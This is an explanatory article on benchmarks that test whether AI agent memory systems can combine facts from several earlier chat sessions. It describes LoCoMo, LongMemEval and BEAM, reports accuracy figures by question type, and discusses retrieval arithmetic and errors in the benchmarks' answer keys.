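# Cross-session reasoning in AI agents: benchmarks that require combining facts from several earlier sessions

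## What a cross-session question is and why it is harder than recalling one fact

Cross-session reasoning is an AI agent's ability to answer a question by combining facts from two or more of its earlier conversations or task runs. An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to converse, operate tools or carry out tasks, often for the same user over weeks or months. The model retains nothing between conversations, so developers store past material and pass parts of it back to the model when a new question arrives. Research on these memory systems often uses two benchmarks: LoCoMo, a set of questions about ten long conversations, and LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about chat histories. Both include some questions that can be answered from one past conversation and others that require several, and agents do markedly worse on the second kind.

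### Sessions, histories and memory systems

A session is one conversation or task run. When it ends, the model loses its working context, the text it could read while producing its replies. The history is all of one user's or agent's earlier sessions, in chronological order. *Just-in-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes the history as H = {s₁, s₂, …, s_T} and treats the memory system as a function that takes a question q and the history H and returns a context c = Memory(q, H) for the model to read. Ideally, c is the shortest context that gives the model its best performance.

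In the storing stage, a simple memory system cuts the transcript of each finished session into chunks of a few sentences. It runs each chunk through an embedding model, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that passages with similar meanings get nearby vectors. It then saves the vector with the text and the date. In the retrieval stage, the system embeds the question too and fetches the k chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's, where k might be 10 or 20. In the answering stage, the language model receives those chunks and the question in its prompt and writes a reply.

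The model receives only the k top-ranked chunks of the history. If the system failed to store a fact, or ranked it below the top k, the model has to answer without it. More elaborate systems save extracted facts, summaries or graphs instead of raw chunks, but they still have to store, retrieve and answer. The main alternative is full-context reading, which puts the entire history in the model's prompt. This method rules out retrieval errors, but it requires processing the whole history for every question and stops working once the history no longer fits in the prompt.

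### Which questions need several sessions

An evidence session is an earlier session that contains a fact needed for the answer. The question "What did the vet recommend for my cat in March?" has one evidence session. It tests long-term memory, and may be a hard test if March was two hundred sessions ago, but a system that finds that session has all the facts it needs. A cross-session question has at least two evidence sessions and can only be answered by combining facts from them. The other sessions in the history are distractor sessions, which do not help answer the question, though some may closely resemble evidence sessions.

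A question can need several facts without being a cross-session question, because the facts may all come from one session. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence*, sorted 1,535 LoCoMo questions by the dialogue turns that the benchmark lists as support. Of these, 1,122 rest on a single turn, 332 on turns from more than one session, and 81 on several turns from the same session.

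Facts from different sessions can combine in several ways. One is aggregation, where the answer is a count, sum or list over all the relevant facts and their order doesn't matter. Suppose a user asks in March how to repot the two ferns they brought home from a market, complains in April that the monstera they bought the week before has yellow leaves, and mentions in June, while planning a balcony, that they just picked up three lavender plants. In July they ask how many plants they have bought this year. The answer is 2 + 1 + 3 = 6, a number that appears in none of the sessions. An agent will get it wrong if it misses a purchase, counts the monstera twice because it came up again in May, or includes a fig tree that the user considered but did not buy.

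Comparison questions also use parallel facts, but the answer is only a choice between them, such as which of two hotels cost more. A system that has found just one of the prices has to guess, and will be right half the time.

Suppose a user mentions in February that their sister has moved to Lisbon. In May, in a session about slides, they say they will speak at a conference in Lisbon in October. Later they ask, "Could I stay with family during the conference?" The question mentions neither Lisbon nor the sister, so the agent has to connect the conference to Lisbon and Lisbon to the sister before it can answer that the user could ask to stay with her. These are called chained facts because one provides the information, here the name of a city, needed to find or interpret the next.

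A dependency exists when one fact determines another. Suppose a user says they always park in the garage next to their office, then mentions in a later session that the office has moved. The garage on record is now probably wrong, though the user never corrected it.

Yan and colleagues, who generated training questions for memory agents, use slightly different categories. They distinguish between finding a fact in one session, connecting facts across sessions, and summarising many sessions. Connecting includes comparison and tracing where something came from. Summarising includes listing the members of a set, totalling, and describing how a state changed.

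### How much accuracy falls

Li and colleagues also measured the effect of spreading out the evidence. In October 2026, they reported LoCoMo results for four memory systems, including their own, QEMem, with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 as the answering models. An LLM judge graded each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Memory system | Haiku 4.5, one supporting turn | Haiku 4.5, several sessions | Opus 4.5, one supporting turn | Opus 4.5, several sessions |
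|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEMORI | 79.9 | 63.3 | 84.8 | 66.3 |
| SimpleMem | 80.8 | 72.0 | 83.8 | 71.7 |
| MemR³ | 86.8 | 59.0 | 90.1 | 63.3 |
| QEMem | 92.1 | 81.3 | 94.0 | 83.4 |

Every system scores 9 to 28 percentage points lower when the evidence spans more than one session. Using the stronger model raises most of the scores, but the drop stays about as large. MemR³ is the best of the three older systems on single-turn questions and the worst of them on cross-session ones, so how well a system finds one fact is a poor predictor of how well it combines several. However, 269 of the 332 cross-session questions belong to LoCoMo's "multi-hop" category and may be harder for other reasons, and all the questions come from only ten conversations.

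### The arithmetic of missing evidence

Part of the drop is what one would expect from multiplication. Assume that a system finds any given evidence session with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that it finds all n of them is then 0.9ⁿ:

- two sessions: 0.81
- three sessions: 0.73
- six sessions: 0.53

To find all six facts with probability 0.9, the system would need a success rate of about 0.983 on each. That rate covers both storing and retrieving the fact, so a system that preserves 95% of the facts and retrieves 95% of those has a success rate of only about 0.90 on each.

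Independence is a simplification, and the product can be too low or too high. Sessions that describe similar events in similar words tend to be retrieved together, which makes complete retrieval more likely than the product indicates. But only k items are retrieved, and a standard system scores each stored item by its closeness to the question without regard to what it has already picked, so repetitions of one fact can crowd out another. Feng and Fan (2026), in *Recall What Is Missing*, give an example from LoCoMo, where the question is which of Deborah's family and friends have died. The standard ranking returned several records about her father and one about another woman's mother, but left out Deborah's friend Karlie. A larger k reduces this problem but also lengthens the prompt and lets in more distractors.

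There is some evidence that the simple model underestimates the difficulty of retrieving several facts. For NEMORI, Li and colleagues found that retrieval covered all the listed evidence for 82.0% of LoCoMo's single-hop questions but only 31.5% of its multi-hop ones. If the facts behind multi-hop questions were as easy to find as the others, and independent, retrieval would cover all the evidence for about 67% of questions needing two facts and 55% of those needing three. The observed 31.5% is well below both, so either those facts are harder to find individually, or retrieving one makes it harder to retrieve the others, or many of the questions need more than three.

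### Recall and complete evidence

The usual score for retrieval is recall@k, the share of the needed items found among the first k retrieved. If G is the set of items a question needs and T is the set of the first k retrieved, recall for that question is |T ∩ G| / |G|, and the benchmark reports the average over questions. The complete-evidence rate is a stricter score, the share of questions for which T contains all of G.

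Suppose a user mentions buying one plant in each of six sessions and later asks how many they bought. A system that retrieves five of those sessions has 83% recall, but the evidence it retrieved supports a count of five, which is wrong. Missing even one item makes the total wrong, so average recall can be high even when the answers are wrong.

Recall can also understate how well a system retrieves. *PERSIST* (2026), a study of memory in spoken dialogue, reports both measures and notes that recall@1 cannot exceed 50% when a question needs two items. *CloneMem* (2026), a benchmark for AI "clones" of people, grades retrieval at several levels of strictness. The strictest gives credit only when the system has found every item behind every required fact, and the most lenient gives credit when it has found any one item. Two papers that use different levels can therefore report very different recall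 for the same retrieved material.

Feng and Fan report both measures for the standard ranking on LoCoMo. With ten memories per question, average session recall was 82.9% and complete coverage was 77.1%. With twenty, they were 91.3% and 86.2%. The gap of about six points at ten memories comes entirely from questions with several evidence sessions, because a question with only one scores the same on both measures. If questions with several evidence sessions make up about 22% of the set, as the counts by Li and colleagues imply, the gap among them is roughly 27 points.

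Complete coverage is also an imperfect measure, because the listed evidence is not always the only evidence. *Grounding Agent Memory in Contextual Intent* (2026) gives the example of a user asking which hotels came up while planning a trip. The same hotel may appear in the first brainstorm, a later comparison and the final decision, and any of these mentions could be enough. *EverMemOS* (2026) reports that when retrieval found none of the listed evidence sessions for a LoCoMo question, the answer was still correct 12–20% of the time. One such question was whether a speaker named Caroline would pursue writing as a career. Other sessions described her plan to become a counsellor, from which a model could infer that she probably would not. A complete-evidence rate therefore tends to understate how often a model has enough evidence to answer. This redundancy should help less with counting questions,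 which require at least one mention of every item.

Failures of evidence and failures of reasoning then combine. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA*, use this approximation:

P(correct) ≈ P(evidence sufficient) × P(correct given sufficient evidence)

To answer a cross-session question, a system must find every session it needs and then combine the facts correctly. The first step depends on storage and retrieval, and the second on the model that writes the answer. Suppose a counting question needs six sessions and the system finds each one independently with probability 0.9. It finds all six with probability 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. If the model counts correctly nine times out of ten when it has them all, the probability of completing both steps is 0.53 × 0.9, or about 0.48.

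The approximation leaves out correct answers that rest on insufficient evidence, and there can be many of them. With Haiku 4.5, NEMORI retrieved all the listed evidence for 68.8% of questions and answered 90.4% of those correctly. The product of these rates is 62%, but NEMORI's overall accuracy on the same questions was 76.4%. The other 14 points came from questions where it retrieved only some of the listed evidence (59.9% correct) or none of it (36.6% correct). Some of those answers will have been lucky guesses, and some will have drawn on evidence that the benchmark does not list.

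The second factor probably also falls as the number of sessions grows, because the model has to remove duplicates, put dates in order and identify when two sessions concern the same city. Error studies try to measure how much accuracy is lost in each of storage, retrieval and answering.

### Difficulties beyond the arithmetic

The chance of finding a fact, which we have treated as fixed so far, depends partly on how closely the question resembles it. A cross-session question often resembles one of the facts it needs but not another, so retrieval is likely to miss the second. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces an example from LongMemEval in which the user asks how many days a remote shutter release took to arrive. One session gives the order date, 5 February, and another gives the arrival date, 10 February. Retrieval returned the order and other memories, all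 about photography, but the arrival fell below the cutoff. Recall was therefore 50%, and the retrieved memories were not enough to answer the question. Instead of "five days", the agent gave a reply about selling an old tripod.

Sometimes the question does not name any of the things to look for. In a LongMemEval case that Deng and colleagues traced through their system's logs, the user asks on which social media platform they gained the most followers over the past month. The first round of searching found that the user's Twitter following had grown from 420 to 540 and their Facebook following had stayed at about 800. A system that stopped there would have wrongly answered Twitter, because the third round found a gain of about 200 followers on TikTok over three weeks.

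The need for repeated searching is even clearer when facts are chained. A search for "family" and "conference" may well find the session about the slides, but the agent can use "Lisbon" to search for the sister only after reading that session. Across LoCoMo, later search rounds raised the share of listed evidence found by Deng and colleagues' trained system from 55.5% to 80.5%, which still left about a fifth of it missing.

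Storing information is also hard because it happens before anyone knows the question. In February there was no conference yet, so "the user's sister has a new job" would have been a fair summary of that session, but it would have left out the one word needed in October. Yan and colleagues object that memory systems that compress ahead of time can discard details and links between sessions whose importance appears only later. Their design keeps the raw sessions, uses short summaries to help find them, and searches when a question arrives. This preserves the detail but shifts work to when the user is waiting.

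It is also harder to know when to stop searching. A search for a single fact can stop once it finds that fact. In the plant example, the question doesn't say how many purchases there were, so a set of two looks as complete as a set of three. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency*, Li and colleagues search until a fixed budget runs out (three rounds, six retrieval calls and 30 new records in the main configuration), because human checks showed that automatic estimates of sufficiency, made without the reference answer, were too unreliable to decide when to stop. Deng and colleagues do let a model decide when the evidence suffices. With an untrained small model planning the searches, their system stopped before it had found all the listed evidence on 52.5% of LoCoMo questions, and most of its stops came from a verdict that it had enough. They caution that some of those verdicts may have been right,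 since part of the listed evidence can be sufficient.

Finally, some systems process each session separately and never give the model two sessions at once. *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) proposes one such design. As a language model reads a text, it computes intermediate values for every token (a word or piece of a word) and caches them so that later tokens can draw on earlier ones. The proposed system would save one such cache per session. When a question arrives, it would restore each session's cache in turn, append the question, and collect a short output, then pass all the outputs to an aggregator that composes the answer. The model would not need to process the old text again, but attention, the mechanism by which it relates one piece of text to another, would operate only within a session.

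This may do no harm for the plant question, because the aggregator can add up two ferns from one session, a monstera from another and three lavenders from a third. It is more serious for the Lisbon question. The February session mentions a sister but no conference, which comes up in the May session without any mention of family. A reader that sees only one of these sessions could reasonably conclude that it does not answer the question.

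Kfir and Kfir anticipate this. In their design, a session can return partial evidence without an answer. If the aggregator cannot answer the question from that evidence, the system selects the most promising sessions and has the model read their original text together. Joining the saved caches would not be equivalent, because the model computed each one without access to the others. The fallback still depends on the separate readings having flagged the right sessions, or on a further search of the source text. Kfir and Kfir have specified the design and a plan for testing it but have not yet measured its accuracy.

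## LoCoMo and LongMemEval: counting and comparing facts across chat sessions

*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, whose conversations run up to 32 chat sessions. Earlier studies of long conversations had stopped at about five. LongMemEval followed later that year with much longer histories, and a third benchmark, BEAM, extended them to 10 million tokens in 2025. All three have one category of questions that require combining facts from different parts of the history and other categories that need only a single fact, so comparing the categories measures how much harder it is to combine facts.

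### LoCoMo

Maharana and colleagues made the dialogues by giving each of two LLM agents a persona and a timeline of connected life events. The agents chatted over many sessions, sometimes sharing photos, and human annotators then checked and edited the text. The dialogues read like conversations between two people who know each other, not between a user and an assistant.

The public release of LoCoMo has ten conversations of 19 to 32 sessions each. They average about 17,400 tokens, and the longest has about 21,000, according to *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025). Many current models accept prompts of 200,000 tokens or more, so they can process any of these conversations in full without a memory system.

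The LoCoMo release includes 1,986 questions: 841 single-hop, 282 multi-hop, 321 about time, 96 that also need general knowledge, and 446 adversarial ones with false premises. Most researchers leave out the adversarial questions, and *ATANT v1.1* (2026) reports that 444 of them have an empty reference answer. Most published scores are therefore based on the other 1,540 questions.

*RecMem* (2026) defines the multi-hop category as questions that draw on several distinct sessions, while *Goal-Directed Search* requires only several turns, which could all be in one session. Li, Yang and colleagues counted 269 of the 282 multi-hop questions as cross-session, so the two definitions nearly coincide in practice.

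LoCoMo's original metric was F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. F1 penalises correct answers that are worded differently, so most later work uses an LLM judge instead. A judge can recognise a paraphrase, but it still depends on the reference answer being right.

The fullest check of LoCoMo's answer key, Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), found errors in 99 of the 1,540 reference answers, or 6.4%. For one question, the expected answer is a "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the speaker says only "this beauty" and the photo's caption mentions a red sports car. The model name appears only in the search string used to find the stock photo, and no memory system reads that field. Another reference answer places "last Saturday" on a Sunday. A further 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker.

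In a smaller check, expert annotators for *LazyMem* (2026) found wrong reference answers for 19 of 314 LoCoMo questions, a similar rate of about 6%. A system that answered every question correctly would therefore score about 94% if the judge followed the answer key strictly.

The judge may not be strict, however. Penfield Labs wrote a deliberately wrong but on-topic answer to every question and had GPT-4o-mini grade them with the prompts used in published evaluations. The model accepted 62.8% of them. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but passed nearly two thirds of the vague answers that named the topic and gave no details. A system that finds the right conversation but not the right fact can therefore have its answer marked correct.

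In 2026, two developers published LoCoMo scores by category for their own memory systems. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) describes a system that keeps the original messages alongside facts extracted from them by a language model. *MemStrata* (Yadav, 2026) describes one that gives the answering model up to 24,000 tokens of dated excerpts from the original text. Yadav had GPT-5.5 grade the same answers twice, first against the reference answer alone and then with the whole conversation available for checking. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

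| Memory system and answering model | Date | Judge | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eywa, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | May 2026 | GPT-4o | 90.6 | 94.0 |
| Eywa, GPT-4o | May 2026 | GPT-4o | 89.7 | 88.7 |
| Eywa, Kimi K2.5 | May 2026 | GPT-4o | 84.8 | 87.6 |
| MemStrata, Qwen 3.8 27B | October 2026 | GPT-5.5, reference only | 88.0 | 56.4 |
| MemStrata, same answers | October 2026 | GPT-5.5, whole conversation | 94.3 | 81.9 |

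Eywa does about as well on multi-hop questions as on single-hop ones. MemStrata scores 32 points lower on multi-hop questions than on single-hop ones under the first grading rule and 12 points lower under the second, for the same answers. The second rule is fairer in one way, because the judge can accept a correct answer that the reference leaves out. But Yadav reports that the judge also passed several lists that had most of the right items but not all, and a cross-session test should catch that mistake when a question asks for a list. MemStrata's real gap is probably between the two figures.

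Poor retrieval probably doesn't explain this result. MemStrata gave the model an average of 20,857 tokens of evidence per LoCoMo question, including labels, which is more than the average length of a whole conversation. The model probably had most of the history in its context, so its score depended mainly on how well it used that text.

Storage can still make a large difference for systems that extract facts. Joshi ran a smaller answering model, Qwen3 32B, first on a memory store it had written itself and then on one written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Single-hop accuracy rose from 77.7% to 82.5%, and multi-hop accuracy from 57.1% to 84.0%. The review of answers differed somewhat between the two runs, but that is unlikely to explain why multi-hop accuracy rose 27 points and single-hop accuracy only 5.

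LoCoMo can no longer rank the best systems or show how much they still have trouble combining facts from several sessions, because its histories are short, its answer key has errors and its judges disagree so much. LongMemEval avoids some of these problems.

### How LongMemEval works

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LongMemEval*, define a test item as a tuple (S, q, t_q, a):

- S = [(t₁, S₁), (t₂, S₂), …, (t_N, S_N)] is the history, a series of N chat sessions between a user and an assistant, each with its date.
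- q is the question.
- t_q is the date of the question, which falls after the last session.
- a is the reference answer, usually a short phrase. For open-ended questions it is a description of what a good reply would contain.

The system being tested receives the sessions one at a time, in order, and gets the question only after the last one. Each question has a date, and many questions are relative to it. One of them, dated 27 April 2023, is "Which airline did I fly with the most in March and April?" To answer it, a system has to find every flight the user mentioned, discard any outside those two months, count the rest by airline and compare the totals.

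LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own chat history. In LoCoMo, about 150 questions share each conversation, so a single odd conversation can noticeably shift the results. Of LongMemEval's questions, 156 concern a single session: 70 ask for something the user said, 56 for something the assistant said, and 30 for a reply that takes account of the user's preferences. Another 133, labeled "multi-session", involve combining or comparing facts across sessions. The rest are 78 "knowledge update" questions, which ask for the latest version of a fact, and 133 "temporal reasoning" questions, which involve reasoning about dates. Thirty questions spread over these types have a false premise, and the right response is to say that the information is missing.

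The multi-session label leaves out some questions that have several evidence sessions. For instance, a question about how many days a parcel took to arrive may need two sessions but counts as temporal. Wu and colleagues' evidence lists include more than one session for most of the 500 questions and six for some, although a question may not need every session on its list.

Wu and colleagues started each item from its answer and built the rest around it. They listed 164 attributes of a user's life, such as commuting, pets or gift-buying habits, and had Llama 3 70B write a paragraph of personal background for each. Language models then proposed about a thousand questions and answers for each question type. Most were poor, so human experts kept only about 5%, rewrote them, and split each answer into "evidence statements", the separate facts it depends on.

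Each statement then got its own session, in which one copy of a language model played the user and another played the assistant for up to ten rounds. The simulated user was told to mention the fact in passing while asking for help with something else, and to avoid mentioning the question's other evidence statements. A user who has bought a car might mention the purchase while asking about car insurance. Annotators checked for leaks between sessions, made the language more colloquial and edited about 70% of the sessions.

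This is close to how assistants learn about people, and it makes storing facts harder, since a summary of the car session would focus on insurance and might leave out the purchase.

The last step hides the evidence sessions among distractors. Half of the distractors are simulated sessions about other attributes of a user's life, and the rest come equally from two public chat collections, ShareGPT and UltraChat. Wu and colleagues shuffled all the sessions and assigned them dates. The method can produce a history of any length, and they released two standard versions with the same 500 questions. LongMemEval-S has about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens per question, while LongMemEval-M has 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens.

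The distractors come from unrelated topics so that they don't contradict the evidence. This keeps the reference answers valid but makes the task easier than it would be with a real history. Someone who flies often will also mention cancelled flights, colleagues' flights and flights they only considered, and a system that counts flights has to distinguish these from the ones the person took.

Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade responses, and its grades agreed with those of human experts on more than 97% of a sample. They instructed it to reject any response that contains only part of the required information, so an incomplete list counts as wrong on multi-session questions. On temporal questions, they told it to accept a count of days, weeks or months that is off by one.

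LongMemEval may have faulty answers too. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) mentions a few reports of label errors in the benchmark's public repository. The same paper objects that LoCoMo and LongMemEval both mix memory with reasoning, so a low score may reflect a weak answering model, and it proposes tests of memory with little or no reasoning. Such tests would help someone trying to improve a database, but they would leave out half of what cross-session questions need to test, since a user who asks for a total needs the agent to add up the amounts as well as retrieve them.

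### What the 2024 experiments found

The first experiments tested the built-in memory of two commercial assistants, ChatGPT and Coze. This memory was available only through their web interfaces, so in August 2024 human annotators typed the sessions in by hand, then asked the question in a new chat. To keep this manageable, Wu and colleagues used 97 questions with histories of only three to six sessions. For comparison, they had GPT-4o read the same histories directly.

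When the model read the chat histories directly, it answered 91.8% of the questions correctly. ChatGPT's memory system scored 57.7% with GPT-4o and 71.1% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, while Coze's scored 33.0% with GPT-4o and 24.7% with GPT-3.5-turbo. The histories were short enough for the model to read easily, so the lower scores came from the memory systems. ChatGPT usually recorded a fact promptly but often altered it later when compressing its notes. Coze often failed to record facts that the user mentioned only in passing.

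Both assistants did worse when the answer drew on several sessions. With GPT-4o, ChatGPT correctly answered 11 of 16 questions about a fact the user had stated in one session (69%) and 15 of 34 multi-session questions (44%). Coze, also with GPT-4o, fell from 13 of 16 (81%) to 5 of 34 (15%). The samples are small, but one would expect a drop like Coze's from a system that fails to store many facts.

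A second experiment removed the memory system and tested reading alone. In the oracle setting, where the model receives only the evidence sessions, GPT-4o scored 0.870. With the full LongMemEval-S history, it scored 0.606, a relative drop of 30%. Llama 3.1 70B fell further, from 0.744 to 0.334. Both settings included the evidence and differed only in the amount of surrounding text.

Wu and colleagues then tested different memory system designs on LongMemEval-M. In one comparison, they varied whether the system stored whole sessions, single rounds (a user message and its reply), or short summaries and facts extracted by a model. Replacing the original text with summaries or facts lowered overall accuracy because it discarded details, but extracted facts consistently improved accuracy on multi-session questions. Wu and colleagues suggest that extraction puts the same kind of information from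 every session into the same simple form, which makes it easier to find and read.

That explanation fits the earlier plant example. "The user bought two ferns" and "the user bought three lavender plants" are easier to match and add up than two long chats about repotting and balconies. Extraction helps only if it captures the purchases, which a user may mention in half a sentence.

The best design stored the original rounds and added the extracted facts to the text used for search. With ten rounds retrieved, this raised average recall from 69.2% to 78.4% and GPT-4o's accuracy from 67.0% to 72.0%.

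At the answering stage, a method called Chain-of-Note has the model write down the relevant information from each retrieved item before reasoning from its notes. Combined with a structured format for the retrieved items, this raised scores by as much as 10 percentage points in the oracle setting. The benefit was less reliable on the full history, where GPT-4o improved from 0.606 to 0.640 but Llama 3.1 70B fell from 0.334 to 0.286. Taking notes may help a model combine facts it has found, but the model still has to find them among 115,000 tokens.

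### LongMemEval scores in 2026

By 2026, overall scores on LongMemEval-S had reached about 90%. Joshi reports 88.2% for Eywa, using GPT-4o to write the memory, answer the questions and judge the answers. Yadav reports 92.6% for MemStrata with Qwen 3.8 27B, a model small enough to run locally, and GPT-5.5 as the judge. Yadav also gave the same Qwen model evidence retrieved by Letta, another memory system, with every other setting unchanged. The percentages below come from grading against the reference answers.

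| Question type | Questions | Eywa, GPT-4o (May 2026) | Letta, Qwen 3.8 27B (October 2026) | MemStrata, Qwen 3.8 27B (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single session, stated by user | 70 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 94.3 |
| Single session, stated by assistant | 56 | 73.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Single session, preference | 30 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| Multi-session | 133 | 84.2 | 80.5 | 88.0 |
| Knowledge update | 78 | 96.2 | 92.3 | 94.9 |
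| Temporal reasoning | 133 | 87.2 | 86.5 | 93.2 |
| Overall | 500 | 88.2 | 87.6 | 92.6 |

All three systems still do worse on multi-session questions than on single-session ones. MemStrata answers 96.8% of single-session questions correctly when facts stated by the user and by the assistant are pooled, 9 points more than its multi-session score. The gap is 14 points for Letta and 4 for Eywa. Eywa's gap is this small because it does poorly on facts the assistant stated. On facts the user stated, it got every question right, 16 points above its multi-session score. Joshi reports Eywa's results as "retrieval-sufficiency" accuracy and used a different judge, so Eywa's scores are best compared with each other and not with those in the other columns.

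The systems' developers wrote both papers. Yadav acknowledges using LongMemEval questions during development, which may have raised the scores, although MemStrata also correctly answered 39 of 40 questions that Yadav had kept out of tuning. Small differences in score mean little because repeating the same requests changed the grades of 1.5% to 2.3% of answers, and a single question is worth three quarters of a point in the multi-session category.

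The amount of evidence appears to matter more for multi-session questions than for others. An earlier version of MemStrata with a limit of about 7,000 tokens answered 92 of the 133 multi-session questions correctly, while the version with a limit of 24,000 answered 117. The later version answered one fewer question correctly about facts stated by the user. Yadav also changed other parts of the system between the two versions, so the larger limit may not account for all of the improvement.

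The method of choosing evidence matters too. MemStrata starts from a set of excerpts that an older retriever selected, then ranks further excerpts in two ways: by the similarity of their embeddings to the question and by the words they share with it. An excerpt that ranks r₁ on the first list and r₂ on the second gets the score

1/(60 + r₁) + 1/(60 + r₂)

so a high place on either list helps, and a good place on both helps more. The system then moves the best excerpt from each session to the front of the queue, which stops one talkative session from using up the whole budget. When Yadav replaced all this with a plain keyword search under the same token limit, the multi-session score fell from 117 to 93. A question about "large purchases" shares no words with a chat about car insurance.

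Yadav also tested the same Qwen model on the entire history, which averaged about 109,000 tokens. It answered 464 of the 500 questions correctly (92.8%), compared with 463 when given MemStrata's excerpts of about 23,000 tokens. In 2024, GPT-4o scored only 60.6% with the entire history. Different judges graded the two full-history results, but a gain of more than 30 points must mostly reflect better reading by newer models.

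This supports an objection from Penfield Labs, who argue that LongMemEval-S has become a test of context windows rather than memory, because its histories fit in the prompts of most current models. A memory system can still save money on this version by sending the model less text, but the results can hardly show that the system is needed.

LongMemEval-M is harder to dismiss, since 1.5 million tokens exceed most models' prompts. There, MemStrata's excerpts cover about 1.6% of the history instead of 22%. The questions and evidence sessions are the same as before, so Yadav's comparison shows what happens when the number of distractors grows about tenfold:

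| Question type | Questions | Correct on S | Correct on M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-session facts (user and assistant) | 126 | 122 | 123 |
| Multi-session | 133 | 117 | 102 |
| Temporal reasoning | 133 | 124 | 110 |
| Knowledge update | 78 | 74 | 71 |

Accuracy at finding a single fact did not fall, but multi-session accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.7%, widening the gap between them from 9 points to 21.

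The multiplication rule from the previous section cannot explain the fall alone. On LongMemEval-M the system succeeds on 97.6% of single-session facts. If the facts behind multi-session questions were independent and equally easy to find, the system would succeed on 0.976⁶ = 86% of questions that need six facts, and most need fewer. The facts must be harder to find, individually or together, when there are more distractors. One likely reason is that a question about a total only loosely resembles each purchase, so a longer history contains more irrelevant excerpts that can outrank the relevant ones.

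### BEAM: one long story instead of many short ones

LongMemEval reaches 1.5 million tokens by mixing in sessions that are unrelated to each other. Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond a Million Tokens* that this makes the task artificially easy, because abrupt topic changes help a system separate the evidence from the rest. Their benchmark, BEAM, has 100 conversations of 100,000 to 10 million tokens, each following one simulated user through a continuous story.

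Tavakoli and colleagues started each conversation from a plan. They gave a language model a topic, a user profile, a circle of family and friends and a timeline, and it wrote a sequence of stages with dated events. They used other prompts to turn the events into user messages, and two models then generated the conversation, including follow-up questions on both sides. One plan was too small for a 10-million-token conversation, so they linked ten. A long trip might take three plans for the preparations, five for the journey and two for looking back on it. New acquaintances appear from plan to plan, but the user's parents stay the same.

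The distractors in such a history are other parts of the same person's story. To answer a question about the budget for the trip, an agent has to find the relevant facts among dozens of exchanges about the trip, many of them about money. This is closer to the difficulty that LongMemEval leaves out by using unrelated filler.

Each BEAM conversation has 20 questions, two for each of ten abilities. "Multi-hop reasoning", which later papers call "multi-session reasoning", is the ability closest to cross-session reasoning. It requires evidence from several non-adjacent parts of the conversation. BEAM is built as continuous dialogue, so these parts correspond only loosely to sessions. Human annotators approved the questions and broke each ideal answer into small criteria. An LLM judge awards 0, 0.5 or 1 for each criterion, and the score is the average, so a list with four of five items earns most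 of the credit. For counting and listing, this rule is more lenient than LongMemEval's.

Tavakoli and colleagues compared three methods: reading the full context, retrieving the five most similar pairs of messages, and using their own system, LIGHT, which combined retrieval with the most recent messages and a running set of notes on important facts. These results are for Llama 4 Maverick in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows LIGHT's score for extracting single facts.

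| History length in tokens | Multi-hop, full context | Multi-hop, retrieval | Multi-hop, LIGHT | Single facts, LIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.152 | 0.225 | 0.353 | 0.518 |
| 500,000 | 0.219 | 0.313 | 0.350 | 0.535 |
| 1 million | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.270 | 0.474 |
| 10 million | 0.000 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.300 |

Scores on multi-hop questions were low even at 100,000 tokens and fell further at 10 million, where none of the four models in the study scored above about 0.13 with any method. Full-context reading failed at that length because no model could take in 10 million tokens, so each read only the latest part that fitted. Retrieving only five pairs of messages also left little room for evidence scattered across many places. Tavakoli and colleagues found that raising the number to 15 improved LIGHT's overall scores at every length, while 20 was slightly worse.

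The 10-million-token results are based on few questions. At that length, scores for abstention, another of the ten abilities, are all multiples of 0.05, which suggests 20 questions of each type. The difference between 0.075 and 0.125 could then come from a single question.

Scores at one million tokens have since risen sharply. Yadav ran MemStrata with Qwen 3.8 27B on a sample of 300 questions, 30 of each type, and GPT-5.5 judged the answers using the official prompt. MemStrata scored 0.762 on multi-session reasoning and 0.864 on extracting single facts. The best multi-hop score at this length in 2025 was 0.293. The answering model, memory system and judge have all changed, so their effects can't be separated. A simpler retriever that ranked excerpts only by embedding similarity scored 0.715 with the same Qwen model, which suggests that most of the gain did not come from MemStrata's method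 of choosing evidence.

Joshi reports a still higher multi-session score for Eywa, 87.8%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 both answering and judging. Unlike MemStrata, Eywa scored lower on single facts, at 81.4%, than on multi-session questions. Joshi presents BEAM as a new benchmark, but its name, ten question types and scoring method match the one from Tavakoli and colleagues, so it is unclear how comparable the two sets of results are. Because the scoring gives partial credit and each type has 30 or 70 questions, neither result is enough to establish whether the multi-session gap has closed on BEAM.

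Yadav's results stop at one million tokens because the MemStrata product does not accept histories above roughly 4 to 6 million tokens. The 10-million-token scores from 2025 came from models that Qwen 3.8 and its contemporaries have long overtaken, so they are a poor guide to how current systems perform at that length. LongMemEval-M suggests that the extra length will still lower scores more on questions that combine facts than on questions about a single fact.

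## MEMLENS: counting across sessions when part of the evidence is in images

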